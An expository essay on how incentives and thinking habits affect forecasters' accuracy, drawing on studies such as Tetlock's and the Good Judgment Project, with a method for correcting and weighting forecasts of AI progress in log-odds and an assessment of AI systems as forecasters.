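Competition for praise can lead forecasters to make different predictions even when they all believe the same thing. For example, ten economists might agree that there is a 60% chance of growth next year and a 40% chance of recession, knowing that newspapers will split their praise equally among those who turn out right. If all ten predict growth, each can expect 6% of the praise, while the first to switch to recession can expect 40%. The switching stops when six predict growth and four predict recession, because each can then expect 10%.

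In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum (1999) developed a model which predicts that forecasters in the industries that gain most from publicity will stray furthest from the average forecast. They compared it with twenty years of American growth forecasts from a survey of professional economists. The average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many regularly strayed far from it. Those in the industries that gain most from publicity did stray furthest, but this is a correlation, and it may arise because people who like attention choose those industries.

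The same incentive exists in AI, where forecasts of superintelligence in two years or the collapse of the whole industry get more coverage than forecasts of steady progress. A reader who sees only the forecasts that reach the news will therefore overestimate how much forecasters disagree.

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. In an invented example, an extreme event happens in one year out of ten. Excitable forecasters predict one in half of all years, chosen at random, so they catch half of the events but also raise a false alarm in half of the ordinary years. Careful forecasters catch only 30% of the events, but they raise a false alarm in just one ordinary year out of eighteen.

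Over twenty years, the excitable forecaster is wrong about ten times and the careful one between two and three times. But if there are equal numbers of both, five out of every eight people who correctly predicted a particular startling event are excitable forecasters, so a magazine that interviews people who predicted it will mostly interview bad forecasters.

Denrell and Fang found in two laboratory experiments and a Wall Street Journal survey of economists that people with more correct extreme forecasts tended to be less accurate overall. The result depends on judging someone by one success, so it is no reason to distrust a person whose complete record is good. It also doesn't make extreme forecasts wrong. If startling events become common, as they did in mathematics in 2026, forecasters who often predict them lose fewer points for false alarms.

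### Tetlock's experts

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock examined how experts' habits of thought relate to their accuracy. From the 1980s until 2003 he collected about 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. Most questions had three possible answers, typically that something would stay the same, increase or decrease.

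The experts were only slightly more accurate than someone who gave every answer the same probability, and they were less accurate than simple extrapolation. Events they called impossible or nearly so happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain didn't happen.

Political views and qualifications made little difference to accuracy, but style of thinking mattered. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place each expert between two types, hedgehogs and foxes, which he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most events with one theory and are confident in it. Foxes combine several ideas, expect exceptions and change their minds more readily. Foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own specialities, perhaps because knowing more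 gave them more ways to defend their theory.

Tetlock also found that experts the media consulted more often were less accurate. Confident people with a simple story make better guests than people who say "on the other hand", so the media may favor hedgehogs. Fame could also make people overconfident. His data can't separate the two explanations because he observed the experts' habits and fame rather than assigning them.

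Tetlock promised the experts in his study anonymity, so the famous ones gained no publicity from bold answers. They were overconfident anyway, which weakens the idea that famous experts exaggerate only for an audience. They may have believed what they said, or the habit may have become hard to drop.

### What the Good Judgment Project tested

Tetlock's next study included experiments. Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament on world events, such as elections, conflicts and currency movements. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned many of them to different conditions.

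*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) reports that training and teamwork both made forecasts more accurate. The training took about an hour and taught people to start from base rates, average several estimates and watch for common biases. Across the four years of the tournament, trained forecasters had Brier scores roughly 6% to 11% better than untrained forecasters. *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) reports that forecasters working in teams were 23% more accurate than those working alone in the first year.

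The project also picked the top 2% of forecasters each year, called them superforecasters and put them in teams with each other. About 70% kept that status from one year to the next. If they had earned it mostly through exaggerated forecasts that happened to be right, nearly all of them would have lost it the next year.

The evidence that frequent updating improves accuracy is weaker. The best forecasters revised their probabilities often and in small steps, while the worst stuck to their first answer or made occasional large changes. But the project didn't randomly assign volunteers to update more, and diligent people may both update more and be more accurate for other reasons. Part of the advantage is also automatic, because the project averaged scores over every day a question stayed open, and someone who checks the news each week has fresher information on most of those days.

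Revising forecasts in small steps may also suit some subjects better than others. An election campaign usually changes a little each day, but the best score on the MATH benchmark jumped when Google released a single model, and XPT's superforecasters didn't raise their forecasts enough afterwards.

### Motive or method?

A rival explanation for all these errors is that people know too little or use poor methods, and that their motives hardly matter. The evidence for method is stronger than the evidence for motive, mainly because more of it comes from experiments.

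| Finding | Kind of evidence | Tested on AI questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Training and teamwork improve accuracy | Randomised experiments | No |
| Foxes beat hedgehogs, and famous experts do worse | Correlation | No |
| Accurate forecasters update often, in small steps | Correlation | No |
| Correct extreme calls go with poor records | Model, laboratory experiments and correlation | No |
| Forecasters who need publicity stray from the consensus | Model and correlation | No |
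| Reputation makes forecasts cautious or vague | Model | No |

People with nothing to sell also make the executives' mistake of expecting work to finish too soon. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students expected to take 34 days on average and took about 56. Even their estimates of how long they would take if everything went as badly as possible averaged only 49 days. They had planned the work without asking how long such work usually takes.

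Senior financial executives are overconfident about things they can't influence. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey asked them for ranges that had an 80% chance of containing the coming return on the American stock market. The return fell within those ranges only 36% of the time, although the executives had nothing to gain by giving researchers ranges that were too narrow.

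Musk had the same reasons to impress investors and hurry his staff when he promised factories as when he promised self-driving cars. The factories and other products that came late were typically about five months late, while the self-driving promises were years late. His motives could explain why both kinds of forecast were too early, but not why the delays differed so much. Tesla had built factories before, but nobody had built a car that could drive itself anywhere. Tesla told regulators that Musk was extrapolating recent rates of improvement, which works badly when each further gain is harder than the last.

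Some errors suggest a motive. Amodei overstated how much of Anthropic's code Claude was writing at the time, which required no forecasting. AI Impacts found that people who chose to make public statements about human-level AI tended to give earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys. This may just be because enthusiasts are more willing to speak in public, but it still skews the predictions the public hears.

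LEAP comes closest to testing whether incentives affect forecasts about AI. Its company staff, economists, computer scientists and policy specialists have very different employers, but they gave similar forecasts when they answered the same questions in the same form. If their professions' incentives distort what they say elsewhere, the effect mostly disappeared in LEAP. The panel has too few company heads to show whether the same would be true of them.

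Good incentives and habits also weren't enough to ensure accuracy in XPT. The superforecasters had no AI product to sell and years of practice with proper scoring rules, yet they underestimated AI progress by more than the AI specialists did. Many of XPT's experts belonged to communities that worry about advanced AI, which might have biased them, but the AI specialists also knew the subject better.

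## How much weight should each source get on an AI question?

Since neither good incentives nor good habits have guaranteed accuracy, a reader with a question about AI does better to consult several sources than to rely on one. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) starts from the same standard advice, to combine forecasts instead of guessing which is most accurate. The weights given to those sources often change the answer less than the earlier decisions about how to interpret the question and which trend to start from.

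### Classify the question

A question about AI can concern capability, deployment or impact, and a source may be good at one and poor at another. Company heads have predicted AI capabilities only a little too early, while carmakers' predictions of when people would ride in driverless cars were years too early. The weight should also depend on the horizon, because the evidence on superforecasters and AI comes almost entirely from questions that resolved within about three years, and *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) warns that superforecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

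The exact resolution rule can matter more than anything else, as it did when LEAP asked about Millennium Prize problems. Forecasts of AGI have a similar problem. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, prediction markets and models based on computing power put it in the 2030s, while AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave 2047. But the survey's date is for HLMI, which is a stricter standard than some definitions of AGI that require only the ability to do most economically valuable work. Averaging the dates would mix answers to different questions, so it's better to use only the sources that answered the question at hand.

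### Start from a measured trend

If somebody has measured the quantity for several years, its trend is usually the best starting point. Individual participants in the XPT did not beat trend extrapolation, and there was no evidence that even their median did.

Forecasts of AI's own forecasting ability are a more recent example. A simple extrapolation in the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from January 2026 to November 2027. LEAP's panelists forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. Their median dates were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public, according to *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions.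 The institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably reached parity, so the extrapolation came closest. This is only one case, though, and the panelists were forecasting when AI would beat the score, which is harder than matching it.

Deciding which years to extrapolate from can be difficult. In January 2026 the best model could complete software tasks of about five hours half the time, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecast 24 hours because she suspected that progress had sped up. Within weeks a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, a gain that would have taken about eight months at the older pace. The estimate was very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

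Todd (2026) describes the same difficulty in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In early 2025 Todd, who later joined the LEAP panel, often forecast the midpoint between the long-run trend and the faster one that had begun in 2024. The hedge was reasonable, but progress followed the faster trend. A reader can at least calculate both trends and treat them as a range.

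The data behind these trends are less independent than they look. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined 71 quantitative results on AI progress and found that 52 came from one METR programme, with shared tasks and methods. METR has also revised its test. Among seven models with results on both versions, a doubling on the old version corresponded to roughly a 2.3-fold rise on the new one, so anyone who joined the two series could have mistaken the change of test for faster progress.

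Capability trends are also a poor guide to what AI does at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) examined the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. Benchmark-based estimates were 33 times the figure from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the figure from Google's.

Some questions, such as whether AI will prove a particular theorem, have no trend to extrapolate. The other sources should then get the weight a trend would have received, and the answer deserves less confidence.

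### Collect one forecast of each kind, and correct it

A reader needs one forecast from a company head, one median forecast from AI experts, and one forecast from superforecasters or a forecasting platform. Five company heads who agree should count as one source, because they have mostly seen the same evidence and have similar things to sell. The four professions LEAP surveyed also gave similar answers, which suggests that polling another kind of expert would add little.

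The next step is to allow for each group's usual error. The table combines the record so far with Todd's comparison of forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026.

| Source | Error on capability | Error on deployment and impact |
|---|---|---|
| Company heads | Slightly early, so "six months" means six to 18 | Years early on cars, so at least double the wait |
| AI experts | Too slow on benchmarks and mathematics | Probably too fast on driverless taxis, too slow on the use of AI at work |
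| Superforecasters | Too slow, by more than the experts | Too slow on AI revenue, too fast on climate technology |
| Trend | Too slow when progress speeds up | Little change was a good forecast for jobs and economic growth |

The experts' largest known error in forecasting AI capabilities is in mathematics. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, according to Todd.

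Dates are easy to correct. If a company head says something will happen within a year, Todd's rule changes the forecast to one to three years. If every date in that range is equally likely, there is a 50% chance it will happen within two years.

These corrections could easily go too far. The corrections for capability forecasts come mostly from a few years in which progress sped up, and they would make forecasts worse if progress slowed down. Forecasters also learn from their mistakes, and applying a full correction to a forecast someone has already revised would correct the same error twice. Todd says he had fixed his main mistakes by the end of 2025, and LEAP's superforecasters have raised their estimates of AI's impact.

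### Averaging in log-odds

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 75% is odds of 3 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has about +2.2 and 10% has about −2.2. To combine forecasts, one multiplies each source's log-odds by its weight, adds the results to get a total L, and converts L to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−L).

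Log-odds also make probabilities easy to correct. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that if a source exaggerates its log-odds by a factor of k, dividing them by k corrects them exactly. With k = 2, a forecast of 80% becomes 67%. This works for overconfidence, which pushes forecasts away from 50% in both directions. A group whose forecasts are always too slow needs a fixed amount added to its log-odds instead. Adding 0.5 raises a forecast of 6% to about 10%. Nobody has established how large the amount should be.

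Suppose the question is whether an AI system will reach a certain score on a new benchmark within two years. The trend reaches that score exactly at the deadline, so it implies a 50% chance. After any corrections, the company head's forecast is 65%, the expert median 25% and the superforecasters' median 10%. The table averages these invented figures using three sets of weights.

| Source | Forecast | Log-odds | Weights favouring the trend | Equal weights | Weights favouring the company head |
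|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company head | 65% | +0.62 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Expert median | 25% | −1.10 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Superforecasters | 10% | −2.20 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Trend | 50% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Combined log-odds | | | −0.71 | −0.67 | −0.41 |
| **Combined forecast** | | | **33%** | **34%** | **40%** |

The first set of weights is based on strong opinions about who deserves trust, but switching to equal weights changes the answer by only one percentage point. The effects mostly cancel out, because giving the company head less weight lowers the answer and giving the superforecasters less weight raises it. Quadrupling the company head's weight, from 0.1 to 0.4, changes the answer by only seven points.

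Changing a single forecast can affect the result as much as changing the weights. If using the faster of two plausible trends raises that forecast from 50% to 70%, the combined estimate under the first set of weights is 41%. Time is therefore probably better spent checking the trend than arguing over the weights.

Comparing scores can't settle such arguments quickly either. If 33% were exactly the right forecast for every question of this kind, it would take about 700 independent questions to show with reasonable confidence that it has a better Brier score than 40%. Showing that it beats 34% would take about 35,000.

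Not everyone agrees with averaging log-odds. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who put the chance of something at 10% and 1%. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging the log-odds gives about 3.2%. If one of the experts is right and nobody can tell which, 5.5% is the correct answer. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if each expert has part of the truth.

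The choice of average matters most when one source is extreme. In the example, a plain average with equal weights gives 37.5%, fairly close to the log-odds average of 34%. But if the superforecasters had said 1% instead of 10%, the plain average would be 35% and the log-odds average 22%. A reader who suspects that an extreme forecast is careless should use the plain average, or at least calculate both.

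### When averaging misleads

An average of forecasts may not be extreme enough if the sources have different evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to take any value. Two experts each see one flip come up heads, and each gives a probability of 2/3 that the next flip will be heads. The right combined forecast is 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 3/4 if they saw different flips, because together they have seen two heads.

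Forecasters often deal with this by "extremizing", or pushing the average further away from 50%. This has improved scores in forecasting tournaments, but it is riskier on AI questions because everyone reads the same benchmark results and one another's predictions. For instance, LEAP panelists cited Hassabis when they forecast a Millennium Prize solution, so averaging the panel's median with his forecast would have counted his opinion partly twice.

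Weighting the sources differently cannot correct an error they all share, because the combined forecast always lies between the lowest and highest individual forecasts.

The opposite problem arises when one source knows something the others don't. Suppose the company head in the example says 95% after watching an unreleased model reach the score. The first set of weights would give 38%, which is far too low if the head is telling the truth. The right response is to set the weights aside and assess the evidence.

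Such cases are probably rare, and outsiders can seldom be sure of one. Private knowledge is most plausible when a forecast describes a specific result for the company's own product in the next few months, and much less plausible when it covers the whole economy in 2030. Even inside a company, such knowledge may not help, as Anthropic's failure to foresee the Riemann proof shows.

### AI systems as forecasters

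AI systems can now answer forecasting questions cheaply and in minutes, so they are an obvious source to add. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), the best system, from Cassi AI, had an accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters' median (p = 0.41). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also close enough that chance could explain the difference. The data can't show whether these systems or the superforecasters are better, but that doesn't prove they are equally good.

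Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, whereas they normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. The AI systems have kept improving since then. The superforecasters and the AI systems also answered different questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute confirmed in Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

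Good Judgment also criticises the questions. Half of them come from forecasting platforms and are supposed to test judgement about unusual events, but one of the institute's examples was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which forecasters can largely answer from climate data. Good Judgment has a business reason to defend superforecasters, but these are fair criticisms of the test.

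Its most serious objection is that AI systems may be copying the platform prices they are shown. One model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices ForecastBench had given it. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 50, Dominus found that the benchmark's own AI models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price. The best AI system scored about 5.7 points above copying, and the superforecasters about 4.7. But the superforecasters had the price too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

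Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which its professional forecasters and the AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. The professionals can discuss the questions, and the AI systems can't see the professionals' forecasts. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 1.25 points per question on 99 questions in spring 2026. A gap of that size means the AI team gave the actual outcome a probability about 1% lower than the professionals did, for example 49.4% instead of 50%. A year earlier the gap was 20 points, or about 18%.

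The professionals' lead in spring could have been luck. It shrank to 0.26 points (p = 0.935) in the summer contest, although the top four individual forecasters were still human (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in a separate Metaculus competition in August. De Neufville, who works with one of the companies that build these systems, had written a year earlier that they couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

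None of these tests covers long-range questions about AI. The spring contest's questions all resolved within about five months, and Good Judgment notes that ForecastBench's longer-range questions are still pending. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) includes several models' forecasts of benchmark scores for 2026 and 2027. All the forecasts showed further gains, but the size of those gains varied substantially between models.

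The limited evidence on forecasts of AI progress isn't encouraging. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they also did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what would happen if a certain law passed. This makes them less useful for choosing policies.

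For now, an AI system should share the superforecasters' weight rather than getting its own. AI systems and superforecasters have similar short-range records, often start from the same prices and have made the same mistake about AI. If an AI system in the worked example also forecast 10%, adding it as a fifth equal source would lower the combined forecast from 34% to 27%, even though it might add no new evidence.

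### The case against fixed weights

Weights based on past accuracy depend on which past forecasts a reader looks at. A reader who learned from driverless cars might give company heads no weight. In the example, splitting the weight equally between the other three sources gives 25%. A reader who learned from Todd's 18 months might give the company head a weight of 0.4, which gives 40%. A reader who learned from climate technology would distrust specialists' optimism, while one who learned from AI benchmarks would draw the opposite lesson.

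There are also too few independent outcomes to average these lessons. Driverless cars, job automation, climate technology and AI progress provide perhaps four. The results on benchmarks, mathematics and AI revenue count as one outcome because they all reflect the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models.

The one advantage of fixed weights is that people can't adjust them until they get the answer they want. A reader can keep most of that advantage by choosing roughly equal weights before looking at the forecasts and changing them only for a stated reason, such as a missing trend or good evidence of private knowledge. The example's weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 are defensible for a short-range capability question with a well-measured trend, but no study has shown that they are better than equal weights.

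The last step is to write down the question, its resolution rule, every source's forecast, the corrections, the weights and the combined result. Keeping the separate forecasts is important because it lets anyone test later whether other weights would have scored better. Exact numbers also make it possible to revise a grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo first judged that progress was at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, but an update to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026, after more data came in.
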